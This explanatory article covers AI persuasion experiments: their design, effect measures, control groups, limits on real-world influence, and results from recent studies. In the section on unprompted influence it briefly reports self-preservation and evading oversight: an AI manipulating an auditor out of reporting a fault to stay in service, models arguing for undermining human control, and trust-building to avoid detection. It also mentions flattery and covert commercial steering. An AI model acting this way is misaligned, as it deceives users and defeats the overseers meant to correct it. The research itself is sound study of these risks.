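# What Instructed AI Persuasion Experiments Can and Cannot Show About Real-World Risk

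## What it means to test a model by telling it to persuade

AI persuasion means artificial intelligence changing people's beliefs or behaviour. The AI is usually a large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which learns from enormous amounts of text to reply to what people type. Psychologists and political scientists have long studied how people persuade one another, and in recent years they have applied the same methods to these models. In early experiments, people typically read one short text written by a model. In newer ones, people chat live with a model, and the samples are larger. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in the UK.

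In most of this research, the model persuades because researchers tell it to, sometimes with an instruction as simple as "be as persuasive as you can". This is *instructed persuasion*, in which a model moves a person towards a stated belief or action because someone has told it to. Instructing a model to persuade is a sensible way to find out what it can do. It is harder to judge how far the results apply to chatbots in ordinary use, and the answer depends on the danger in question.

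### How the experiment runs

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that is now close to standard. The researchers recruit and pay participants through an online survey company. Each participant reads a policy proposal and rates her agreement from 0 to 100. The researchers average three such ratings to reduce measurement error. Software then randomly assigns her to a treatment or control group.

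In the treatment group, she chats with a model that has a system prompt, a set of instructions she cannot see. The prompt names the position to argue for and usually a strategy, such as supplying plenty of facts. In the control group, she chats with a model about a neutral, non-political topic. She can end either conversation after two turns, and it stops at ten. A turn is one message from her and one reply. The median persuasive conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Afterwards she rates the proposal again. Some teams also ask her weeks or months later to see how much of any change has lasted.

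Random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so a gap between their final ratings must come from the conversations or from chance. With large samples, chance is unlikely to produce a large gap.

### From ratings to a persuasive effect

Suppose six people rate the claim that cities should charge drivers to enter the centre. The numbers are invented.

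| Participant | Conversation | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Persuading model | 30 | 45 |
| Ben | Persuading model | 45 | 54 |
| Carl | Persuading model | 60 | 69 |
| Dina | Unrelated chat | 35 | 36 |
| Eve | Unrelated chat | 45 | 49 |
| Finn | Unrelated chat | 55 | 56 |

Both groups start at an average of 45. The persuading model's group ends at 56 and the control group at 47. The *persuasive effect* is the difference between the two final averages, 56 − 47 = 9 points. This is smaller than the first group's 11-point rise because the control group also rose by 2 points, without anyone trying to persuade them. People keep thinking about a question after being asked it, and few give exactly the same number twice.

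Real groups rarely start level, so researchers usually fit a regression, which in its simplest form is

second rating = a + b × first rating + effect × treated

where "treated" is 1 for people who met the persuading model and 0 for the control group. If the treated group had happened to begin two points higher, and first ratings carried over fully into second ones (b = 1), the regression would put two of the nine points down to the head start and leave an effect of seven.

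An effect of nine points is the average change across participants, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Everyone could have moved by nine points, or one person in ten could have moved by 90 while the rest did not move at all.

### Why the control group matters

The same conversation can yield several different effects, depending on what the other group did in the meantime. Keep the treated group's final average at 56:

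| Comparison | Average there | Effect | What the effect captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control group, only the treated group's own first ratings | 45 | 11 | Everything that happened between the two ratings |
| Chat about an unrelated topic | 47 | 9 | A persuasive conversation, against no argument at all |
| Neutral chatbot on the same topic | 50 | 6 | The slant, with the effect of discussing the topic taken out |
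| Static text arguing for the same side | 53 | 3 | What the live chat adds to reading an argument |

All four comparisons appear in the literature or in discussion of it. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, had people decide on US defence spending with either a neutral chatbot or one that framed the issue around particular values. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave their control group information cards to flip over, and the cards favoured one side. A small difference between the model and the cards could mean that the cards also persuaded people, so it does not show that the model had little effect.

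The right control group depends on the purpose. A leaflet is the fair comparison if a campaign is replacing its leaflets with a chatbot, while a chat about an unrelated topic is the fair comparison if voters would otherwise have heard nothing on the subject. A measured effect means almost nothing without its comparison, which headlines often omit.

Studies also differ in the outcomes they measure. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled studies that measured attitudes, intentions or actual behaviour, using five-point scales, 101-point scales or yes-or-no outcomes. It converted each result into Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual answers. A nine-point difference on a scale where answers typically spread by 30 points gives a *g* of about 0.3. The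 conversion gives the results a common unit, but it does not make an opinion about a message equivalent to an action.

Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios. If 40 of 100 people sign a petition after talking to a model, the odds of signing are 40 to 60. If 25 of 100 sign after reading cards, the odds are 25 to 75. The odds in the first group are twice those in the second, so the odds ratio is 2, although the share of signers is only 15 percentage points higher.

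### Persuasion and manipulation

A rating scale can show that someone's view changed, but not how. To distinguish between kinds of influence, much of the field relies on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which treats *persuasion* as influence that shapes a belief or an action and that a person could in principle resist. Coercion, by contrast, works through threats or incentives nobody could refuse.

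Some researchers separate persuasion into two forms. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. *Manipulation* bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning, for example by deception or pressure. Their example is a fitness coach who persuades a client rationally by citing the proven health benefits of exercise and, in the same session, manipulates him by shaming him about his body. As the example suggests, real conversations tend to mix the two, and a single before-and-after rating cannot show which one had the effect. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy", even though they set out to study manipulation.

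Honest persuasion can still cause harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone persuaded by honest argument to feed a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. They call this outcome harm. Manipulation also causes what they call process harm, because it interferes with a person's ability to decide for themselves, even if the decision turns out well.

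Researchers disagree somewhat over whether manipulation requires intent. One definition that El-Sayed and colleagues quote requires it, and Akbulut and colleagues write of "deliberately" getting around a person's reasoning. But the definition that El-Sayed and colleagues adopt for AI output is based on the means a text uses and its likely effect on the reader, and leaves intent out. This is more workable for language models because their intentions are hard to establish.

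### Capability, propensity, attempts and elicitation

*Capability* is how persuasive a model can be when it tries, under given conditions. A model that is told to argue for the driving charge and shifts opinion by nine points has shown that much capability in that setting.

*Propensity* is how often a model tries to persuade or manipulate under given conditions. If 100 users ask for the quickest way across town and the model starts arguing for the charge in four of the chats, its propensity to do so under those conditions is 4%. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats both capability and propensity as necessary, because capability shows what harm a system could do and propensity helps show how likely that harm is. Methods for measuring propensity are less developed than those for capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) introduced a mathematical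 model for measuring propensities, but its first four scales did not include a tendency to manipulate. They covered a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and a tendency to give opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (October 2026) adds traits from earlier psychometric work on AI.

*Attempt rate* is narrower than propensity. It is the share of conversations in which a model told to persuade argues for its assigned side. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) sorts replies into attempts, refusals and answers that make no attempt. If a model is told to argue for the driving charge in 100 conversations, and it argues in 80, refuses in 15 and gives a neutral overview in five, its attempt rate is 80%. An attempt counts whether or not it works. Counting answers without an attempt separately identifies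 evasions that a count of refusals would miss. For example, one model told to promote luring minors through fake profiles instead described how the police use such profiles to catch offenders.

*Elicitation* is the prompting, training and tools that testers use to get a model's best performance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it). A test measures only performance. If the model in the driving charge example shifts people's views by nine points with a one-line prompt, but would shift them by 12 with better instructions and a search tool, the test has an *elicitation gap* of three points. Refusals can also lower a score. Developers can avoid this by testing a *helpful-only model*, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones.

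### Three ways a model comes to influence people

In the simplest case, a person misuses a model to persuade others. A campaigner, a scammer or a state's propaganda office decides what the model should argue and directs it at an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use models this way to hold two-way text conversations. The standard experiment resembles misuse most closely, because in both someone tells the model to persuade. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the work by Akbulut and colleagues, King (2026) describes the tests as simulated misuse and adds that behaviour in a controlled lab setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

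A company or another operator can also give its own chatbot a hidden aim. The model is still following instructions, but the user has come for help and assumes the advice is meant to serve them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a small version of this. People chose an e-book with the help of a chatbot that was covertly promoting a fifth of the catalogue, and most did not notice. One arm of the Google DeepMind study is similar. Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a covert goal, but told it not to deceive anyone and did not direct it to use manipulative tactics.

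Finally, a model may influence its users although nobody asked it to. This is *unprompted influence*, and it covers two quite different things.

In *self-initiated manipulation*, a model manipulates people in pursuit of an aim that nobody gave it. For example, an AI system might talk an auditor out of reporting a fault in order to stay in service. Kowal and colleagues tested whether models would argue for undermining human control when asked outright. They acknowledge that this differs from the more worrying scenario, in which a model builds a user's trust over time to avoid detection.

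The other kind of influence has no aim. A chatbot's flattery can make a user surer of a bad plan, and when it gives the same option as its default answer every time, people take it. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events shifted readers' social and political opinions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this can happen even when the facts are right and the question was neutral. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) had already raised the possibility that a model with lopsided training data might steer shoppers towards the products that appeared most often in that data. Searching such a model for a scheme would turn up nothing. The difference matters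 in practice because only a model that pursues an aim can change tactics when one fails.

### The question about limits

The nine points come from paid participants who had one conversation with a model instructed to persuade them. Most people want to know about *deployed influence*, the change in belief or behaviour that a system causes among the people it reaches in ordinary use. Given stated assumptions, an *upper limit* is a value that this influence cannot exceed, and a *lower limit* is one that it cannot fall below.

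For misuse, the nine-point estimate could be too low or too high. A determined campaigner may train or prompt a model better than the researchers did. But his targets can leave the conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues noted in 2025 that it is unclear how many people would sit through a demanding political discussion with an AI system outside a survey. When an operator has a hidden aim, users have chosen to come and may have their guard down, which the standard experiment does not reproduce. With unprompted influence, no one instructs the model to persuade, but the effect is not necessarily smaller, because a 14-minute chat about one policy is a poor stand-in for months of daily advice on other subjects. Whether the measured effect is an upper limit on deployed influence, a lower limit, or neither therefore has to be judged separately for each of the three cases.

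## When a measured effect sets an upper or a lower limit on real influence

Unlike an experiment with paid participants, a campaign has to win people's attention before it can persuade anyone, and it needs the effect to survive until polling day. A simple formula separates these steps:

influence per targeted person = share who engage × attempt rate × effect when an attempt is made × share of the effect that lasts

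The targeted people are everyone a campaign tries to reach, including those who ignore it. Engaging means having a conversation with the model. The last factor is the part of the effect that remains when the person votes, buys or otherwise decides.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) use a shorter version of the same idea in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They take it from the political scientist John Zaller, who split persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. They point out that research on language models has measured almost only acceptance.

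Here is an invented campaign whose chatbot is exactly as persuasive as it was in an equally invented experiment:

| Factor | Experiment | Campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Share who engage | 100% | 2% |
| Attempt rate | 100% | 100% |
| Effect when an attempt is made | 10 points | 10 points |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 100% (measured at once) | 40% |
| Influence per targeted person | 10 points | 0.08 points |

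If the campaign targets a million people, 20,000 of them talk to the chatbot. They move by 10 points on average, and on polling day they are still 4 points from where they would otherwise have been. The other 980,000 do not move. The average effect on polling day is therefore 4 points among people who talked to the chatbot and 0.08 points among everyone the campaign targeted.

A published persuasive effect usually averages over every conversation in the treatment group, including any in which the model refused or dodged. If the model argued its side in 80% of conversations and the published effect is 8 points, the effect per attempt is 10 points, assuming the other conversations had no effect. An estimate of real influence that multiplies the 8 points by 80% would count the refusals twice.

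The share of an effect that lasts depends on what researchers measure. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues with a 2024 model, the chatbot moved people by 0.363 points on a five-point index of immigration attitudes, and 57% of that shift (0.206 points) remained five weeks later. But support for one of the policies in the index rose by about 13 percentage points at first, and less than 40% of that increase (about 5 points) remained at the follow-up.

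### When averages can be multiplied

The formula is exact if each factor is measured among the people who are left at that stage. The attempt rate has to be measured among people who engaged, and the effect among those the model then tried to persuade. The lasting share has to be the later average effect on that last group divided by the earlier average effect on the same people.

In practice the numbers come from different groups. The engagement rate might come from advertising data and the effect from a paid panel. Multiplying them is then valid only if the people who engage are, on average, as easy to persuade as the panel. If half the panel moves by 20 points and half does not move, the average effect is 10 points. The campaign's influence is then 0.16 points per targeted person, twice the earlier figure, if the 2% who engage all come from the half that moves, and zero if they all come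 from the other half.

People do seem to differ widely in how far an AI can move their opinions. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked participants for their opinion after every message from GPT-5, then sorted 84 participants into two clusters by how their opinions changed. The 44 people in one cluster barely moved, while the 40 in the other had an average final shift more than ten times as large. The sample is small, and grouping people this way will tend to produce one group that moved and one that didn't. Still, an average across both clusters would describe neither well.

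The size of the effect also depends on people's starting opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people whose initial agreement was fairly low (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 points among people whose agreement was fairly high (the 75th). They suggest that part of the difference may arise because people who already agree have less room to move. The panel average would therefore probably overstate the effect of a campaign chatbot that attracts mostly supporters.

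*External validity* is the extent to which a causal finding holds for other people, settings, treatments and outcomes. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) attributes most concerns about it to effects that vary from case to case. The same variation makes the multiplication unreliable.

### What has to hold for a limit

The ratio of a system's influence in deployment to its influence in the laboratory breaks down into four ratios, one for each factor. The laboratory effect is an upper limit on deployed influence if none of the four is above one, and a lower limit if none is below one. If some are above one and others below, whether it is an upper or a lower limit depends on their sizes. This assumes that the conversations move people in the intended direction.

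When each person has a single conversation, the experiment already sets three of the factors at or near their maximum. Everyone engages, a willing model tries to persuade nearly every time, and the effect has had no time to fade. These factors can rise little in deployment, except that a model that often refused in the test could try more often elsewhere, and an effect could grow afterwards if the conversation leads someone to read more. Otherwise, whether the laboratory figure is an upper limit depends on the effect per attempt. The figure is almost never a lower limit on a one-off campaign's effect per targeted person, because that would require everyone targeted to engage and the effect to last.

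The effect per attempt could be smaller or larger outside the laboratory. Hackenburg and colleagues made one version of their AI write about as much as the debaters did, around 50 words a message, and wait about a minute and a half before replying. Its effect fell from roughly 14 points to just under 10. A chatbot on a messaging app where people expect short replies might lose a similar amount, but a campaigner with better training data or a more trusting audience could exceed the laboratory figure.

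When some factors make real influence larger than the laboratory effect and others make it smaller, the sizes of those factors can show whether the effect is an upper or a lower limit. In the invented campaign, the laboratory effect is 10 points, which is 125 times the influence per targeted person of 0.08 points. If the campaigner's chatbot were three times as persuasive as the researchers' version, that influence would rise to 0.24 points, and the laboratory effect would still be an upper limit.

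Often the sizes are unknown because no experiment has varied the relevant conditions separately, and a larger sample does not solve this. In *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials*, the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argue that a trial's estimate applies to its own sample, and that extending it to anyone else needs a justification, even if the sample was drawn from the wider group in question. *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials*, a tutorial for mental health researchers, distinguishes two such extensions. Applying an estimate from a sample of British panel members to the population they came from is *generalising*, and applying an estimate from a survey platform to a different context, such as a messaging app, is *transporting*.

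Under one definition, which *External Validity* (2015) quotes from the economist Charles Manski, full transport requires the outcomes in the experiment to have the same distribution as they would in the actual programme. A limit requires less, only that one number be no larger than another, and formal methods exist for finding such limits from explicit assumptions.

*A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) presents a sensitivity framework for experiments run at a handful of sites. It applies the framework to small loans to poor households, using trials in six countries to predict the effect in Bosnia. Six countries allow at most five independent comparisons, but the analysis has nine terms for features of the lending environment, such as interest rates and loan sizes. Several combinations of features would therefore fit the same results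 but imply different effects in Bosnia. More borrowers in each country would make each country's estimate more precise without adding a comparison.

Their simplest numerical example can be adapted to invented chatbots. Suppose one experiment uses short conversations without a search tool and finds an effect of 5 points, while another uses long conversations with a search tool and finds 6.2. We want to estimate the effect of short conversations with the tool. If the two features simply add up, they contribute 1.2 points together, but the tool might add 10 points while the length subtracts 8.8. Now assume that neither feature changes the effect by more than one point in either direction. The tool must then add between 0.2 and 1 point, so the effect of short conversations with the tool lies between 5.2 and 6. Both limits depend on the data and the assumption. If the analyst had assumed a maximum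 of half a point each, the two features could have added at most 1 point together, which would contradict the observed difference of 1.2.

### Three things people want to know from one result

People use the same persuasive effect to answer different questions, and it limits the answers to different degrees:

| Quantity | After a clearly positive result | After a null result |
|---|---|---|
| What this model did in this setting | An estimate with a margin of error | An estimate near zero with a margin of error |
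| The most any actor could get from the model in that setting | At least the measured effect, less the margin of error | Little is known, unless the testers tried harder than any actor will |
| The model's average influence across a population | Unknown without the other factors in the formula | Unknown for the same reason |

Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that reading a test score as evidence of capability is an inference that already assumes some theory of what capability is. For persuasion, much of the disagreement about whether a measured effect is an upper or a lower limit comes from people making assumptions from different rows of this table.

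A positive result sets a lower limit on the most an actor could achieve, because an effect that has occurred once is possible. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of a model that manipulates users in a controlled setting. Its success shows that it can manipulate users at least that well in that setting. They add that it is unclear how well a capability shown in one context carries over to another. The limit also assumes that the actor has the same access as the testers, who may have used a version of the model that the public cannot get.

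In 1983, the psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments by arguing that they show what can occur, even if it rarely does. By this standard, a persuasion study's artificial setting is a problem only when someone uses the result to estimate what usually happens.

Sampling error lowers the limit somewhat. If a larger version of the driving-charge experiment found an effect of 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 12, a cautious reader would take 6 as the lower limit. Sampling error matters more when testers try many things and report the best. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates of how persuasive individual humans were and checked whether any beat the AI. In one version of the analysis, three did so by the usual statistical standard, fewer than the 16 or so that chance alone would produce with that many comparisons. A developer who tries dozens of prompts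 on people and picks the winner could also be misled by chance. Testing that prompt again on new participants would show how much of its lead was due to chance.

Null results are much less informative about the maximum. A small study may have missed a real effect, and even a large one covers only the prompts, tools and conditions that its authors tried. Barnett and Thiergart say there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out the best a model can do. In their example from cybersecurity, GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a benchmark. When other researchers gave it better tools, it exploited 71% at the first attempt.

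In a persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI had a 4.1-point lead over debaters who had received extra coaching. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, its lead was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Someone who had run only the restricted comparison might have concluded that the AI was no better than an expert human.

A null result does set an upper limit in one case. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could rule out a form of misuse if they were better than any attacker at getting the model to do it. They think this is possible in principle, for instance if the testers can retrain the model and attackers cannot, but they do not think current tests meet this condition. The condition fails if attackers can download or steal the model.

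Estimating the average influence across a population requires a different kind of study from estimating the maximum. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that large samples are necessary only for estimating average performance. To find the best performance, a few intensive attempts may be enough, and testers can step in when a refusal or technical fault interrupts one. Persuasion is a partial exception because opinions are noisy, so even the best prompt needs many participants to show its effect. Still, a study of the maximum should use the strongest persuader researchers can build, while a study of the average should use the systems people actually have, on the subjects they bring up.

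### Small shifts that add up

The formula covers one conversation. Many people talk to the same assistant every week, so a very small effect per conversation could add up to a large one.

In another invented case, an assistant shifts its users' views on some subject by 0.2 points per conversation, perhaps because of how it frames the news, and each user has 50 such conversations a year. If the shifts add up and do not fade, the users end the year 10 points from where they would have been. This is the same effect as the chatbot had in the first example, but nobody has made a persuasive case. The attempt rate has no role here, since nobody told the assistant to persuade. The 0.2 points is an average over all its conversations on the subject.

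A standard experiment with one conversation would almost certainly miss this. Suppose final ratings have a standard deviation of about 15 points after researchers adjust for initial ratings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 88,000 people in each group. The largest study described so far had almost 77,000 people in total. A well-run experiment could therefore find no effect even if the assistant were moving its users by 10 points a year.

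How far these shifts add up over repeated conversations depends heavily on how quickly they fade. If a tenth of the accumulated shift disappears before each new conversation, the total after 50 conversations is just under 2 points. If only a fiftieth disappears, it is 6.4. Later shifts may also be smaller, because the people who are easiest to persuade will have less room left to move. Moore and colleagues found something like this within single conversations, where the people who moved a lot did so early and then drifted part of the way back. Those conversations lasted four turns, and a year of ordinary use could look quite different. A direct test would randomly assign people to two versions of an assistant for several months and ask for their views at intervals, including some time after they stop using it.

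### The case for each reading

Those who treat laboratory effects as an upper limit on real influence start with attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and argues that getting people's attention is the hard part. His argument is strong for a campaign that has to find its own audience, because engagement multiplies everything else in the formula. It assumes that nothing in deployment increases the effect by as much as inattention and forgetting reduce it.

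Estimates of how much an effect shrinks outside an experiment are largely guesswork. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals what share of a video's effect in their survey would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube ad. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues assumed that the video would keep 1% of its effect, the lowest answer, and that the chatbot would keep 100%, which they acknowledge may be too high. On that basis, they estimated the cost per persuaded voter at $100 for the video and $48 to $74 for the chatbot. At the experts' median of 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

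Simon's premise is also weaker for companies that already have an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes to talk about politics. A company that gave such a chatbot a hidden aim would not need to buy anyone's attention. Its users would also come back, so the one-conversation formula would not be enough.

The argument for treating a measured effect as a lower limit is that researchers have one budget and a few months, while a determined actor can keep improving the prompt, retrain the model or choose more susceptible people. Chen and colleagues add that chatbots will probably become more persuasive as users come to trust them, though their own experiments involved only single conversations. The argument assumes that someone with at least the researchers' access will do at least as well in a comparable setting.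 That is hard to dispute as a claim about the most an actor could achieve with a model. But it does not establish a minimum effect on an electorate, most of whom may never open the chat, and it leaves open whether the same figure limits manipulation that a model starts on its own.

Others hold that the measured effect sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on real influence. *When randomization is not enough*, an article on conflicting trials of beta-blockers, explains the idea with Cartwright's notion of a causal capacity. A drug can have a stable power to slow the heart and still help patients in one health system but not in another, because the benefit also depends on surrounding conditions. A model may likewise persuade an attentive stranger on a survey platform but have no effect in a crowded news feed, or have a larger effect on a trusting user over a long relationship. This reading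 assumes that some factors increase outside the laboratory and others decrease, by unknown amounts.

That last assumption holds better in some cases than in others. Anyone who doubts the upper limit for the one-off campaign would have to explain what could multiply the campaign's influence by 125. For the everyday assistant, the result more than triples if a fiftieth of the effect fades between conversations instead of a tenth, and an experiment that ends after one conversation can't measure how much fades.

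## Experiments in which people talk with a model told to persuade them

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments that compared leading AI models with human persuaders, from ordinary survey workers to world champion debaters. They analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three experiments measured opinions on ten UK policy proposals. Each participant chatted by text with either a person or a model, and the researchers did not say which. They told the models to give plenty of information, the approach that had worked best in the team's 2025 study of prompts and training.

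The least experienced persuaders were 132 online workers with no preparation. To find better ones, the researchers held a three-week knockout tournament for 1,154 workers and invited back roughly the top tenth. They also hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters picked the issues for everyone, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

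| Persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved opinions by about 13 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic, more than any group of humans did. Among people who began opposed to a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the human groups. Some of those who switched may have moved only slightly across the midpoint of the scale.

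Between the first and second experiments, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt, see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, and see how far each of those conversations had moved the other person. Afterwards they wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance. The last two rows of the table understate how much the gap closed, because they use different sets of AI conversations. Within each experiment, the AI's lead over the debaters was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

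### Why length and speed mattered

The AI was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters when it had to match the length and speed of human messages. This was a severe restriction, because without it the AI averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words a message in the first experiment.

Delaying the replies was easy, but the models followed word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

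today's target = (debaters' average − *p* × model's average so far) / (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of the planned conversations already collected. If a model had averaged 60 words halfway through, its next target would be (54 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 48 words, which would bring its final average down to the debaters' 54.

The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the chat and how well they felt understood fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

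This is good evidence that the quantity of information matters, although 13 group averages cannot rule out other explanations. The restriction also changed length and speed together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Claims did not have to be true to be associated with a larger effect, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false also had almost no correlation with participants' sense that their partner had lied (*r* = 0.05).

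### Asking for real money

In the fourth experiment, the persuaders tried to get people to give part of a £1 study bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, which had been the most persuasive in the earlier experiments. The researchers told it to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. A control group of 341 people chatted with a model about a neutral topic before deciding how much to give.

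Compared with the control group, people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7-pence difference between the two effects is more precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1. The AI persuaded more people to give something, by 6 percentage points, and its donors gave larger amounts.

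The canvassers had to type, could not paste in prepared text and could not start a message while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the interface may have slowed people down and that humans may be more persuasive in speech or face to face. They did not slow the AI in this experiment, so it is unclear whether it would still have beaten the canvassers if it had replied at human speed.

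The money was real but the amounts were very small, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over to large or recurring donations, or to votes. They also cite earlier work that found no correlation between AI's effects on opinions and on actions, and found that conversations dense with information did less to make people act politically. A model's score on a 0 to 100 opinion scale is therefore a poor guide to how much money it could raise.

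### Voters in three countries

People's views on policy proposals are easier to shift than their loyalty to a presidential candidate, at least in the US. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of two leading candidates before national elections in the US, Canada and Poland. The study included 2,306 Americans and, according to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. Each US chat had three rounds of messages and took about six minutes, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

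American participants moved about 2 to 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale towards the candidate the chatbot argued for. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) compare this with political advertising, for which a realistic estimate is a shift of less than one percentage point in vote choice. The comparison is loose because the two measures differ. Participants who initially favoured the other candidate moved most. Press reports put the larger of the two cross-party shifts at just under 4 points, but Science News attributes it to Harris voters and The Doctor Will See You Now to Trump voters.

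The shifts in Canada and Poland were larger than in the United States, but accounts differ on how much larger. In the journal's peer review file (2025), the researchers say in one passage that the effects were two to three times the American one, and imply in another that they were about ten times as large. A reviewer read the results as roughly 10 points in Canada and Poland, compared with 2 in the United States.

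Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day:

| Country | Candidate the chatbot supported | Increase in stated votes for that candidate (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| US | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
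| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

These figures compare people who talked to one candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the rival's, so they add together the shifts toward each candidate. A campaign whose rival has no chatbot should expect a smaller effect. For example, among Americans who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, the share planning to vote for her rose by 2.1 points between the two surveys.

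The researchers also told the chatbots in the American experiment to encourage their candidate's supporters to vote and to discourage opponents. Supporters said they were about 2.5 points more likely to vote, while opponents' stated likelihood did not change significantly. There was little room for an increase, because the median participant had already said 100%. In Canada, neither candidate's supporters became significantly more likely to vote overall. Stated likelihood rose by more than 5 points among those who had started below the median, but people selected for a low first answer tend to give a higher second one anyway.

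According to the peer review file, about 34% of the effect in the American experiment remained after 41 days, which would be less than one point on the preference scale. Lin and colleagues also ran an analysis that assumed the conversation had no lasting effect on people who did not answer the second survey, and the remaining effect was still statistically significant.

Facts seem to have mattered here too. The pro-Poilievre chatbot raised the stated vote for him by 7.2 points between the two surveys, but by only 2.5 points when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence. They also told that version to avoid rational argument and critical thinking, and a reviewer called the prompt "extremely lobotomizing". The effect may therefore have shrunk partly because the chatbot had little left to say.

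### Why older studies found a draw

Hölbling and colleagues searched the literature up to May 2025 for experiments comparing AI with human persuaders. Only seven met their criteria, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate estimates. On average, AI and humans were about equally persuasive (difference *g* = 0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09).

Hölbling and colleagues report an *I*² of 76%, which means about three-quarters of the variation between estimates reflects real differences between studies instead of sampling error. The narrow confidence interval is for the average across these studies, so a new study's estimate could easily fall outside it.

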